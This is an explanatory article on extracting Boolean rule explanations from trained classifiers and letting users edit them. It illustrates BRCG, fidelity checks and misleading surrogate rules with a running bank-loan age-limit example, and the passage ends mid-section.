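# Editing machine learning models through Boolean rule explanations

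## Boolean rules as explanations, and why users want to edit them

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, for example by marking an email as spam or a loan application as approved. It learns from past cases whose classes people have recorded. Accurate classifiers often combine many features in ways that nobody can read off from their parameters, so researchers have built methods that explain a model after training. One family of methods summarises the model as Boolean rules, which are if-then statements that join simple tests with AND and OR.

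Most explanations let users see that a rule is outdated or wrong but give them no way to correct it. Research on editing through rules tries to let users change the rule and have the system's predictions change to match.

### The terms, on one loan rule

The standard example comes from Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*. A bank has a model that learned from past loan decisions, and a program that looks for rules matching the model's output returns this one:

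IF age > 30 AND income > 50k AND education = Masters, THEN approve.

Each test in it, such as "age > 30", is a condition, made of a variable, a comparison and a value. The three conditions joined by AND form a clause, and the clause together with the class "approve" is a rule. In symbols, a rule is a pair (*e*, *p*), where *e* is a function that returns 1 for every applicant who satisfies the clause and 0 for everyone else, and *p* is the class the rule assigns to applicants for whom *e* returns 1.

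One clause rarely accounts for every approval. Suppose the model also approves people who have an income above 120k and own a house. Joining the two clauses with OR gives a rule set in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) explain in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* that the clauses have no order, and a case gets the class if at least one of them holds. In a decision list, by contrast, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, and Dash and colleagues cite a user study that measured the extra effort this requires of readers. The lack of order also helps people edit a rule set, because the meaning of a clause does not depend on the clauses above it.

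A rule's coverage is the set of cases that satisfy its clause, or their share of all cases. If 80 of 1,000 applicants are over 30, earn more than 50k and hold a master's degree, the rule covers 8% of them. Coverage depends only on the clause and the applicants' features, not on the bank's decisions about them.

The rule set is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the predictions of a more complex one. The imitation is imperfect because the bank's model uses many features besides age, income and education. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree, so if they give the same answer on 930 of the 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 93%. Accuracy instead compares predictions with the correct answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes two purposes that people often confuse: explaining a model's predictions, which requires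 fidelity, and replacing the model, which requires accuracy on new cases.

### A new policy, and the usual remedies

Now the bank lowers the age limit from 30 to 26. The model may keep refusing applicants aged 27 to 30, because it learned from decisions that followed the old limit.

The bank could relabel its old records and retrain the model. Somebody would have to go through the refused applicants in that age band and decide who would have received a loan under the new limit, which is slow and takes judgment because some of them had other weaknesses in their applications. The bank could instead wait for new applications, label those by the new policy and retrain, but Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) point out in *FROTE* that the deployed model stays less accurate until enough new data has come in. Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most informative cases for a person to label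 before retraining, reduces the number of labels. Labelling may still be too much work, though, and a bank that has to decide on applications as they arrive may not be able to choose which ones to label.

A filter placed after the model takes effect immediately, approving everyone who satisfies the new clause, whatever the model predicted. But it cannot separate refusals caused by age from refusals with other causes. Take two applicants aged 28, both with a master's degree and an income of 60k. The model refused one because of her age and the other because he has missed repayments on an earlier loan. The filter approves both. If the bank wanted to move the age limit and keep everything else the model had learned, approving the second applicant is a mistake. If the policy is a legal entitlement for anyone who meets the three conditions, approving both is correct. Daly and colleagues' system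 supports both readings. It can treat the user's rule as a hard constraint, which imposes the user's label, or as a soft one, which uses the model's prediction for an input altered to reflect the rule.

Daly and colleagues argue for keeping the model rather than writing the bank's whole policy as rules, because a user may be unable to specify the entire decision but can easily correct one or two key variables. A rule system as accurate as the model might also need so many narrow rules that nobody could read it.

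Users have a practical reason to edit rules when policies change, but they may also simply disagree with a rule. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how strong this second motive is. They asked 14 university students to build rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease, and showed them a more accurate guideline rule and the accuracy of their own. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, even when those rules were less accurate. One participant said that the more she attended to accuracy, the less she used logic. Although the students wanted their own rules, they were much less sure how to set the numbers in them. They often asked for help with thresholds, and several tried one cut-off after another to see whether the accuracy changed. However, they were working on unfamiliar problems with nothing at stake, and a loan officer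 may know exactly where the age limit lies.

### Three cases a user may meet

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) categorized the situations in which a user might want to intervene. Their framework, explanatory interactive learning, is the forerunner of rule editing. The learner shows the user a case, its prediction and an explanation, and the user responds to whichever part is wrong.

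Under the bank's new policy, the model refuses a 40-year-old with an income of 20k, and the explanation is based on income. The model is right for the right reasons, so the user has nothing to do. The model also approves a 35-year-old because she is over 30. She should get the loan, but the age threshold in the explanation is out of date, so the model is right for the wrong reasons. When the model refuses the 28-year-old whose only shortcoming was her age, the prediction itself is wrong.

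Relabeling can correct only the refusal of the 28-year-old. Someone checking only predictions would not notice a problem with the 35-year-old, although her case reveals the same fault. Daly and colleagues adopt the three cases and let the user edit the rule in the two where something is wrong. The user changes the clause when the reason is wrong, and can also change the class when the prediction is wrong.

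Both papers assume that a wrong prediction comes with a wrong explanation. But when the rules come from a surrogate, they can differ from the model's reasoning. The model may reject someone because of missed repayments, while the nearest available rule is based on age. A user who then edits the age condition corrects the surrogate's mistake without changing the model's reasoning.

### Marking a feature as irrelevant

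Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, explains predictions with LIME rather than with rules. LIME is an existing technique that fits a simple model around a single case and lists the features that influenced the prediction for or against. When the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the features that should not have counted. CAIPI then copies the case, keeps its label, replaces the values of the marked features with random or alternative ones, and adds the copies to the training data. If a loan officer marked "postcode" for an approved applicant, the model would next train on several copies of that applicant, all labelled as approved but with different postcodes. A model that relies on postcode fits those copies badly, so retraining reduces that reliance.

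They tested the idea on a modified version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a patch in one corner whose shade indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections learned to rely on the patch and reached 48% accuracy on the test pictures. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and adding several raised it above the 85% achieved by the method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which penalises a network during training for sensitivity to inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. The gain is large, but the annotator was a simulation that found every false feature and made no mistakes.

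Another experiment used tiny coloured images that two different rules classified equally well. Corrections steered a classifier designed to use few features towards whichever rule the experimenters chose, but had little effect on one that spread its weight over many features. Whatever form the feedback takes, a correction helps only if the model can represent the corrected concept and is under some pressure to settle on it.

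Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to watch a program learn to classify images of nine pixels. The students saw the same images, predictions and labels in three sessions, and only the explanations differed. Without explanations, six students (35%) believed that the program had learned the correct rule. Eleven (65%) believed it when the highlighted pixels settled on the right corners, and two (12%) when they did not. The percentages are rough because the group was small, and none of the students corrected anything. The experiment shows that people adjust their trust to the reasons they see, which is a precondition for useful editing.

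### What a label, a feature and a rule convey

In the bank's case, the forms of feedback differ in how fully they specify what the bank wants. A corrected label specifies that one 28-year-old should get a loan, but not whether the model went wrong over her age, her job or her postcode, or how far the correction extends to other people. Marking a feature as irrelevant gives more information about the cause, but it doesn't suit this case because the bank still wants an age limit, only a different one, and ignoring age would let in applicants of 19. The edited rule specifies the variable, the new threshold, the other conditions that must hold and the resulting class. It therefore defines the outcome the bank wants for every applicant it covers, including those of ages for which the bank has no records yet.

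Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) make the same comparison across the field in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. They argue that editing one clause affects many data points, and that its consequences are clearer to the user than if they re-weighted a feature or changed a training example. *AIMEE* (2023), a study of a rule-editing tool for AI developers, similarly argues that rules spare people from modifying individual rows of data.

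Daly and colleagues compared a rule-based system with active learning on four public datasets, with 50 repetitions. They trained a model on only 2% of the data, then supplied corrections in batches of ten cases. Active learning received the correct labels and retrained after every batch, while the rule system received labels and clauses and never retrained. The rule system rapidly overtook active learning when the user's rule was a hard constraint. With a soft constraint, it soon fell behind because the final prediction still came from the model trained on 2% of the data.

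This result should be discounted somewhat because the "user" was a program whose rules came from the complete dataset, while each label carried information from a single case. The four datasets ranged from 569 to 45,211 cases. An expert who knows the policy well is in a comparable position to the program, but one who is guessing at thresholds, as Chen and colleagues' students did, is not.

Because a rule applies to many cases, an error in it also does more damage than a wrong label, which affects only one training case. A rule with the wrong threshold gives the wrong class to everyone between the right value and the wrong one. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo describe a similar problem with a system that assesses the movements of stroke patients. Edits that improved results for a specific patient could make the model worse when pooled into an update for everybody. Two rules can conflict by assigning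 different classes to the same applicant. Rules also need features that a person can understand. A condition such as "age > 26" is much easier to edit than one on the brightness of a single pixel.

### Where an edit can act

An edited sentence on a screen changes nothing until some mechanism connects it to the predictions, and researchers have tried four points of attachment.

The edit can change the model's output while leaving the trained model as it was. Daly and colleagues store the user's changed rules, called feedback rules, in an overlay, which checks each new application against them at prediction time. The new age limit takes effect immediately. Alkan and colleagues object that such patches accumulate and become hard to maintain, and that the overlay works poorly when a feedback rule differs too much from what the model has learned.

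Their own method changes the training data instead. It generates artificial applicants who fit both the feedback rule and the patterns in the existing records, and then retrains the model. This builds the age limit into the model, but it requires retraining, and how closely the new model will follow the rule is somewhat uncertain.

A more radical option is to replace the original model with the rule set. If the bank decides by the rules themselves, changing 30 to 26 changes its decisions exactly as the edited rule states, and fidelity is no longer a concern because the rules aren't describing another model. The accuracy of the decisions then depends entirely on the rules.

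Chen and colleagues' program, CoExplain, takes the user's rules as a decision tree, a branching set of conditions, and turns it into a neural network with the same structure. Each threshold becomes an adjustable number in the network's first layer. The threshold of 26 is a starting value, which further training may move to 27 if that fits the data better, unless the user locks it.

Whichever mechanism the bank chooses, it then needs to find out whether the edited model behaves better and whether people understand it better. The model should follow the new limit for the applicants the rule covers, stay as accurate as before on everyone else, and do what the bank meant as well as what it typed. People should understand the model well enough to predict what it will decide about the next applicant.

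## Extracting Boolean rules from a trained model

Extracting rules from a classifier is itself a classification problem. An algorithm takes a table of cases, each labelled with the class the model gave it, and searches for a short rule set that produces the same labels. The algorithm uses only the model's outputs, so the same procedure works on a logistic regression, a neural network or a large collection of decision trees.

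Daly and colleagues turn every feature into yes-or-no conditions and label the data with the model's predictions. They then use Boolean rules via column generation (BRCG), a method Dash and colleagues developed, to search for a rule set that reproduces one class, and repeat the search for the other class.

### Conditions and labels

Here are ten invented applicants for the bank's loan. All of them hold a master's degree, so the table omits education.

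| Applicant | Age | Income | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 62k | approve |
| B | 45 | 80k | approve |
| C | 39 | 55k | approve |
| D | 29 | 130k | approve |
| E | 27 | 140k | approve |
| F | 41 | 45k | refuse |
| G | 28 | 60k | refuse |
| H | 36 | 58k | refuse |
| I | 47 | 40k | refuse |
| J | 24 | 30k | refuse |

The model refused H because he has missed repayments on an earlier loan, a feature the table also leaves out.

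BRCG accepts only features with the values 0 and 1. A categorical feature such as region therefore becomes two conditions for each category, such as "region = north" and "region ≠ north". For a numerical feature, Dash and colleagues use the deciles as thresholds, which are the nine values that split the cases into ten groups of equal size. Each threshold gives one condition for values above it and one for values at or below it, so each numerical feature yields 18 conditions.

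This step limits what the rules can express. IBM's open-source explanation toolkit, AIX360, includes a tutorial on American medical spending with age thresholds at 7, 14, 23, 31, 38, 47, 54, 61 and 70. If a model trained on such data switched its decisions at 30, the closest available condition would be "age > 31", and a user could not tell whether the 31 came from the model or from the list of thresholds. The toolkit can also take thresholds from decision trees, as shown in its notebook *feature binarizer from trees*. A user who knows the real limit could ask to include it among the candidate thresholds. The invented example needs only three thresholds, 30 for age and 50k and 120k for income, which give six conditions.

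Because the rules are meant to describe the model, its decisions supply the labels: A to E are positives and F to J are negatives, whatever the bank's staff decided. Suppose the staff had agreed with the model on every applicant except H, whom they approved. A rule set that approved only A to E and H would match all ten of the bank's records, so its accuracy would be 100%. Its fidelity would be 90%, because it would differ from the model's decision on H.

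Rules fitted to the true labels describe the bank's lending history, including parts the model never learned. They suit a bank that wants to replace the model, but not a user who wants to correct it. BRCG runs the same way on the true labels and on the model's predictions.

### The integer program

Many rule sets could reproduce most of the model's decisions. BRCG chooses among them with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let *P* be the set of positives and *Z* the set of negatives. *K* is the set of all possible clauses, and *Kᵢ* contains the ones that case *i* satisfies. The variable *wₖ* is 1 if clause *k* goes into the rule set and 0 if it does not, and *ξᵢ* is 1 if the rule set misses positive case *i*. The program is:

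minimise Σ *ξᵢ* (over all *i* in *P*) + Σ *wₖ* (over all *i* in *Z* and all *k* in *Kᵢ*)

subject to:

- *ξᵢ* + Σ *wₖ* (over all *k* in *Kᵢ*) ≥ 1, for every *i* in *P*
- Σ *cₖwₖ* (over all *k* in *K*) ≤ *C*
- *ξᵢ* ≥ 0 and *wₖ* is 0 or 1

The first sum counts the positives that no chosen clause covers. For each negative case, the second sum adds one for every chosen clause the case satisfies. A refused applicant who satisfies two approval clauses therefore adds two, because someone would have to remove both clauses to correct the mistake. Dash and colleagues call the total the Hamming loss. The first constraint requires each positive to be either covered by a chosen clause or counted as missed. The second keeps the rule set short by limiting the total complexity of the chosen clauses to *C*, where a clause's complexity *cₖ* is one plus its number of conditions.

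Three candidate clauses for approval score as follows.

| Clause | Complexity | Approved applicants it misses | Refused applicants it covers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age > 30 AND income > 50k | 3 | D, E | H | 3 |
| income > 120k | 2 | A, B, C | none | 3 |
| income > 50k | 2 | none | G, H | 2 |

A complexity limit of 3 allows only one of them, and "income > 50k" has the lowest loss. It agrees with the model on eight of the ten applicants, so its fidelity is 80%.

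A limit of 5 allows any two clauses. The best pair is "(age > 30 AND income > 50k) OR income > 120k", which covers all five approved applicants and wrongly covers only H. Its loss is 1 and its fidelity is 90%. The pair of clauses that mention 50k misclassifies only G and H, but its loss is 3 because H satisfies both clauses and counts twice.

The limit also determines what a user can edit. At a limit of 3, the explanation omits age, so a user who wanted to lower the age threshold would find no condition to change, even though the model still depends on age just as much. At 5, the condition appears. Because the limit affects more than readability, whoever sets it should know which policies people are likely to want to change.

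### The second rule set

An approval rule set gives no reason for a refusal, because a refused applicant fails every clause. Daly and colleagues therefore run BRCG again with the labels swapped. For the ten applicants, with the same limit of 5, this gives "income ≤ 50k OR (age ≤ 30 AND income ≤ 120k)" for refusal, which covers everyone the model refused except H. A loan officer can now correct the explanation for G, which is that the model refused her because she is 30 or younger and earns no more than 120k. For problems with more than two classes, the same step compares each class in turn with all the others.

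The age limit now appears in both the approval clause and the refusal clause. If the officer lowers it to 26 only in the approval clause, G satisfies a clause for each class, and the rules conflict. Daly and colleagues assume in their experiments that no conflicts arise, and recommend a conflict analysis that would show users which other rules an edit affects.

### Finding clauses without listing them

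The integer program takes the enormous set of all possible clauses as given. Six conditions allow 63 combinations. A dataset with 23 numerical features, each cut at its deciles, has up to 414 conditions. With 414 conditions, there are nearly 12 million clauses of exactly three conditions, and the total number of clauses of all lengths has 125 digits. Earlier methods first collected conditions that often occur together and then chose among those combinations, which could exclude a good clause before selection began. Dash and colleagues use column generation, a technique from large-scale optimisation that starts with a few clauses and creates others only when they would improve the result.

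The algorithm first drops the requirement that each *wₖ* be a whole number, so a clause can be, say, half selected. That turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Solving it also produces values called dual variables. The dual variable *μᵢ* measures how much the loss would fall if positive case *i* no longer needed covering, and *λ* measures how much it would fall if the complexity limit rose by one unit.

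In the example with ten applicants and a complexity limit of 5, the search starts with the single clause "age > 30 AND income > 50k". The loss is 3, from D, E and H. D and E each have a dual value of 1 because each adds one to the loss. The dual values of A, B and C sum to 1 because covering them adds one wrong approval, H. The dual value of the complexity limit is 0 because the clause uses only 3 of the 5 units.

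The prices make it possible to value a clause that is not yet in the program. Its reduced cost is

Σ *δᵢ* (over *Z*) − Σ *μᵢδᵢ* (over *P*) + *λc*,

where *δᵢ* is 1 if case *i* satisfies the clause and *c* is the clause's complexity. The formula charges for the negatives the clause would cover and for its length, and credits it with the positives. A clause is worth adding if the result is below zero. "Income > 120k" covers D and E and no refused applicant, so its reduced cost is 0 − 2 + 0 = −2. "Income > 50k" covers all five approved applicants but also G and H, which gives 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The first is the better addition, and adding it brings the loss down from 3 to 1.

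The example tried two known clauses. To find the best clause without trying them all, BRCG solves a second integer program, the pricing problem, which builds the clause from its conditions. A variable *zⱼ* is 1 if condition *j* goes into the clause:

minimise *λ*(1 + Σ *zⱼ*) − Σ *μᵢδᵢ* (over *P*) + Σ *δᵢ* (over *Z*)

subject to:

- *δᵢ* + *zⱼ* ≤ 1, for every *i* in *P* and every condition *j* that *i* fails
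- *δᵢ* ≥ 1 − Σ *zⱼ* (over the conditions that *i* fails), for every *i* in *Z*
- Σ *zⱼ* ≤ *D*
- *δᵢ* ≥ 0 for every *i* in *Z*, and *zⱼ* is 0 or 1

The objective is again the reduced cost, with the complexity written out. The first constraint allows a positive case to count in the clause's favor only if the case meets all of the clause's conditions. The second penalizes the clause for every negative case that meets all of them. *D* is the maximum number of conditions in a clause.

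BRCG adds the clause it finds, solves the linear program again to get new prices, and returns to the pricing problem. When no clause with a negative reduced cost remains, the linear program is optimal over all possible clauses, including those BRCG never generated. If every *wₖ* is also 0 or 1, the rule set is the best possible one. Otherwise the algorithm solves the original integer program using only the clauses it has generated, and the optimum of the linear program, rounded up, is a lower bound on the loss. In the example the loss cannot fall below 1, because H satisfies exactly the same conditions as A, B and C, so every clause that covers them also covers him.

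Such proofs are feasible for datasets of up to about two thousand cases. Dash and colleagues could certify that their rule set for records of blood donors, with a complexity limit of 15, was within 0.7% of the optimum. For larger datasets, they limited the pricing problem to 45 seconds per round and the whole search to 300 seconds. When the solver found nothing, they used a quick search through clauses of up to five conditions. On the largest datasets, they priced clauses on random samples of the cases and features. The resulting rule sets are still usable, but how far they are from the optimum is unknown.

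### Accuracy and length in the published tests

Dash and colleagues compared BRCG with three other methods that limit complexity. In the conference version of the paper, BRCG offered the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on 8 of 16 datasets, and none of the others did so on more than two. RIPPER, a 1995 rule learner built for accuracy, was about as accurate but often produced far longer rule sets. On 9,871 credit histories from the credit-scoring company FICO, BRCG reached 71.7% accuracy with an average complexity of 13, while RIPPER reached 71.8% with an average complexity of 88. A random forest, a collection of decision trees too large for a person to read, reached 73.1%.

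For editing, the difference in length matters more than a tenth of a point in accuracy. But BRCG does not always find short rule sets. On census income data, its most accurate rule sets had an average complexity of 88, which is a lot to read before changing a threshold. All of these tests used true labels, so they measure how well BRCG predicts outcomes and are only indirect evidence of how closely it can imitate a model.

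Dash and colleagues print one rule set for the FICO data, with two clauses that predict who will repay. The first covers people with at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 70 and revolving debt of no more than 63% of their credit limit. The second covers people with at most 22 satisfactory accounts, who need a risk score of at least 76 but can have revolving debt of up to 78% of their limit.

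Suppose a credit manager raises the 23 to 26. Because the rule set is unordered, the second clause still covers the same people. But people with 23, 24 or 25 accounts now satisfy neither clause, however good their scores, while people with fewer accounts can still qualify. To avoid this, the manager also has to raise the 22 to 25. Lowering the 23 to 20 would be harmless, because a person who satisfies two approval clauses is still approved.

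### The Light version

Daly and colleagues used the "Light" version in AIX360 instead of the full algorithm. It replaces the exact pricing problem with a beam search, which builds clauses one condition at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each length. This is fast, but it can miss a good clause whose first conditions look poor on their own. The Light version therefore loses the guarantee of optimality, since a useful clause may exist even when the search finds none.

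The Light version also replaces the fixed limit *C* with two penalties that the user sets, a penalty per clause and a penalty per condition, which the search weighs against the loss. This is less convenient for someone who wants at most three clauses on a screen, because they have to adjust the penalties until the output is short enough. IBM has since released the same code in a smaller package, *rulelearn*, which it describes as a toolkit for "readable and editable rules".

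The AIX360 tutorial gives an example, using survey data on 18,350 Americans to identify people whose medical costs are above average. After 11 rounds, the Light version returned two clauses. One covers people with a bachelor's degree whose health limits their work, housework or schooling. The other covers people with health insurance who have trouble walking, a below-average score for physical health and, apparently, arthritis. The rules classified 80.9% of people in the test set correctly, against 83.0% for a large ensemble of trees. That gap matters because only 21.5% of people had high costs, so predicting low costs for everybody would already be right 78.5% of the time.

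A user might also mistake the degree condition in the first clause for an irrelevant one and delete it, since a degree does not make anyone ill. The tutorial suggests that the condition stands in for a higher income, and so for the ability to pay for care. Deleting it would extend the prediction of high costs to everyone with limited activity, including people who cannot afford treatment.

In *Model explanations via column generation*, Nair, who also co-authored the rule-editing system, expects BRCG to pick arbitrarily between strongly correlated features. If age and years in employment rise together, the rule set may mention one while the model relies on the other.

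### Trees

The oldest alternative is a distilled tree. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, fits a decision tree to the predictions of a neural network, and later versions apply the idea to other models. Ordinary tree-building methods run short of data at deeper branches because every split divides the remaining cases. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which extends the method, explains that TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial cases when too few reach a branch and having the network classify them. TREPAN also expands the branch that would add most to fidelity first. BRCG could use artificial cases too, since a trained model can label any number of them, although its predictions for unrealistic applicants may not be worth describing.

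TREPAN's splits can be awkward to edit. They are often "M-of-N" tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", and changing one condition alters the effect of the other two. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that these tests also make TREPAN harder to apply with many features. One successor kept TREPAN's sampling method but built a standard tree with one condition per split.

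Each path from the top of a tree to the bottom is a rule, and the paths share conditions. A tree for the ten applicants could first check whether income is above 120k and approve if so, then refuse anyone at 50k or below, and finally apply the age limit to the rest. Changing the age limit affects only that last group. Lowering the first threshold to 100k changes every rule below it, because people earning between 100k and 120k no longer reach the age test. But a tree can't develop the gaps and conflicts that can arise in separate rule sets, because every applicant reaches exactly one decision, whatever the thresholds.

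### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's anchors, introduced in 2018, explain one prediction at a time. An anchor is a clause that the case satisfies and under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction, say 95% of the time. For applicant B, "age > 30 AND income > 50k" would be too weak, because the model approved only three of the four people in the table who satisfy it. The anchor would need another condition, such as "no missed repayments". In practice, the method estimates how often the prediction stays the same using artificial variations of the case rather than a table of records.

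Shaposhnik and a colleague (2019) set a stricter standard by requiring rules about single credit decisions to be consistent with all the model's predictions on past data. The refusal of applicant H would be enough to rule out the two-condition clause for applicant B.

Editing one anchor does not change any other. If A and B have different anchors that contain the same age limit, correcting B's anchor leaves A's unchanged. This works well for an objection to a single decision but poorly for a change of policy, because the user would have to find every anchor that contains the old limit, and the system produces a new anchor whenever someone asks about another case.

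### Decision sets and ordered lists

A decision set, as Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec designed it in 2016, is an unordered collection of rules, each of which assigns a class, so approval and refusal rules appear together. The learning method penalises overlap between rules, but an edit can reintroduce it. If a user widens an approval rule until it overlaps with a refusal rule, the wording of the refusal rule stays the same, but people covered by both get two answers, and the system needs a way to choose between them.

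Dash and colleagues found the published code for decision sets less accurate than BRCG on most of the datasets where they could run it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the code was too slow to run on datasets with many candidate rules, and they suspected it was poorly suited to the kind of thresholds they used.

The order of the rules in an ordered list makes no difference if they all assign the same class, and slides from IBM Research (2018) show the same three clauses written both ways. The order matters when the classes differ. A list for the ten applicants could be: refuse if income is at most 50k; otherwise approve if age is above 30; otherwise approve if income is above 120k; otherwise refuse. The age rule is short because the first rule has already removed everyone on a low income. If the user lowers the first threshold to 40k, applicant F, who is 41 and earns 45k, reaches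 the age rule and gets a loan, even though the age rule hasn't changed. The user therefore has to read all the rules below an edit to know its effect.

For a change like the bank's new age limit, an unordered rule set is probably the easiest of these formats to edit if the software shows the clauses for both classes side by side and flags gaps and conflicts. Without these checks, a tree is safer.

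### The bank-marketing rules

Daly and colleagues print one complete pair of rule sets from their experiments. The task is a Portuguese-style telemarketing problem, predicting whether a bank's client will subscribe to a term deposit.

| Class | Rule set |
|---|---|
| no | nr.employed > 5076.20 OR (poutcome ≠ "success" AND duration ≤ 368) |
| yes | (duration > 280 AND emp.var.rate ≤ −3.00) OR (poutcome = "success" AND nr.employed ≤ 5076.20) |

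The variable "poutcome" is the result of the previous marketing campaign for the client, and "duration" is the length of the last contact in seconds. Daly and colleagues describe "nr.employed" as the number of employees and "emp.var.rate" as the employment variation rate. These rules are the simulated user's, so they describe the clients' behaviour rather than any particular model.

The two rule sets overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. For example, a client with no earlier success who spoke to the bank for 300 seconds when the employment variation rate was −3 or lower satisfies both a clause for "no" and a clause for "yes". Another client with no earlier success, who talked for 400 seconds when the rate was −1 and the employment figure was below 5076.20, satisfies no clause. This can happen because BRCG fitted each class separately, without requiring the two rule sets to be complementary.

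The condition on the previous campaign is the easiest to edit sensibly. If the bank began to record a new outcome, such as "renewed", and its staff knew that clients with this outcome tend to subscribe again, they could add it to the "yes" clause. They would also have to exclude it from the "no" clause, where "poutcome ≠ success" would otherwise cover it. Daly and colleagues consider their system most useful for changes like this and for adjusting thresholds that people understand, such as an age limit.

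A manager can also understand the thresholds on duration, but the bank doesn't know how long a call will last before making it, so changing 368 to 300 cannot help it decide whom to phone. The change could help the bank decide whom to call back.

The employment conditions are poorly suited to manual editing. The algorithm found the threshold of 5076.20 in the data, and a marketing manager would have no grounds for preferring 5050. The decimals suggest that the figure is an economic statistic. If so, it is the same for every client contacted in the same period, and moving the threshold past the statistic's current value would change which clauses apply to all of them at once.

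Clients decide for themselves whether to subscribe, so even a sensible edit to a rule about them is a forecast that may turn out to be wrong in the next campaign. In the loan example, by contrast, the bank decides who gets a loan, so a new age limit is correct because the bank has adopted it.

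## Checking that the extracted rules describe the model

A rule set can match a model on nearly every case and still be wrong about the few cases a user wants to change. The user then edits a condition that plays no part in the model's decisions, and the edit either does nothing or changes something else. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) points out that little work has evaluated or compared the several methods proposed for extracting rules. Anyone who plans to edit rules should therefore test them first. Most of the tests need only the rules, a set of cases and access to the model's predictions.

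### Fidelity where the edit applies

Suppose the bank compares its rule set with its model on 10,000 past applicants, none of whom it used to fit the rules. The two agree on 9,700, so fidelity is 97%. Lowering the age limit from 30 to 26 affects only the 200 applicants aged 27 to 30 who hold a master's degree and earn between 50k and 120k.

| Applicants | Number | Rules and model agree | Fidelity |
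|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the edit | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,580 | 97.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

The affected group is 2% of the total, so it has little effect on overall fidelity. Even if the rules and the model disagreed about all 200 members of the group, overall fidelity would be 95.8%.

The rules refuse all 200 applicants because they are under 30. The model refuses 120 and approves 80, so it has no firm age limit at 30. Suppose it decides these cases by years in employment. A loan officer who lowers the age limit expects 200 more people to get loans, but 80 of them would have got one anyway. The outcome for the other 120 depends on how the system applies the edit. A hard constraint approves them all, overriding an employment requirement the officer did not know about. A soft constraint leaves them refused, because the model did not refuse them for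 their age.

The bank should therefore measure fidelity separately among the cases whose class the edit would change, and it needs enough of these cases to get a precise estimate. With 200 applicants, the margin of error on the 60% is about 7 percentage points, but with 20 it would be about 21. If the records contain too few such cases, the bank can make small changes to real applications and have the model classify the results.

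### Different rules with the same fidelity

Rules and a model can give the same answers while using different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* (2019) with the records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and their top choices were previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

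They fitted three rule sets to this model's predictions, controlling which of the four features each could contain, and measured fidelity on held-out defendants. Then 41 of the students each saw either one of the rule sets or the model itself, which was also a readable set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
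|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rule set 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The rule sets differ by less than two points in fidelity, so fidelity barely helps in choosing between them. A user who wanted to relax the treatment of missed court dates could edit a condition in the third rule set, but the model has no such criterion. The model would still use race, and the user would see no sign of this on the screen.

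The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The remaining six students could explore several explanations of the model, including ones that showed how its predictions differed by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Looking at several rule sets for the same model is a useful check, especially if one of them has to include the feature people are worried about.

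Lakkaraju and Bastani built the misleading rules on purpose. Their experiment shows that such rules exist and that people believe them, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary extraction method produces them. A method such as BRCG could produce them by accident, because it favors short rules that match the model's output, whichever features they use.

### Correlated features

The bail rules could leave out race because other features carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that when features are perfectly correlated, even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, always have the same value. If the model predicts 1 when *x₂* ≥ 0 and the explanation predicts 1 when *x₁* ≥ 0, they agree on every case. Fidelity is 100%, although the model never uses *x₁*. If a user changes the explanation's threshold from 0 to −0.5, the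 model has no threshold on *x₁* to change.

They also give a bound for less extreme cases. Call a rule set or model acceptable if it contains the features users want and omits the ones they object to. An acceptable rule set exists whose disagreement with the original model is at most

*L* + 2*ε_R* + *ε_A*.

Here *L* is the share of cases on which the best unrestricted rule set disagrees with the model. *ε_R* is the share on which the best acceptable model disagrees with the model, and *ε_A* is the extra disagreement from requiring the rules that describe that acceptable model to be acceptable too. If each is 1%, there is a misleading rule set with a fidelity of at least 96%. The term *ε_R* is small when the remaining features can reconstruct the forbidden ones, as they often can in data about people.

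To find out whether the model uses a feature, the bank can change that feature alone. It takes the 200 applicants aged 27 to 30, raises their ages to 31, and counts how many decisions change. If none do, the age condition is a proxy for another feature, which the officer should look for before editing. The altered applicants have to be plausible. For example, a 31-year-old could realistically have six years in employment, but not 25.

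### Contradictory rules from tree ensembles

When the model is an ensemble of decision trees, rules can come directly from its branches instead of from a surrogate. This avoids the error a surrogate introduces by approximating the model, but it produces far more rules than anyone can read, and some of them make no sense.

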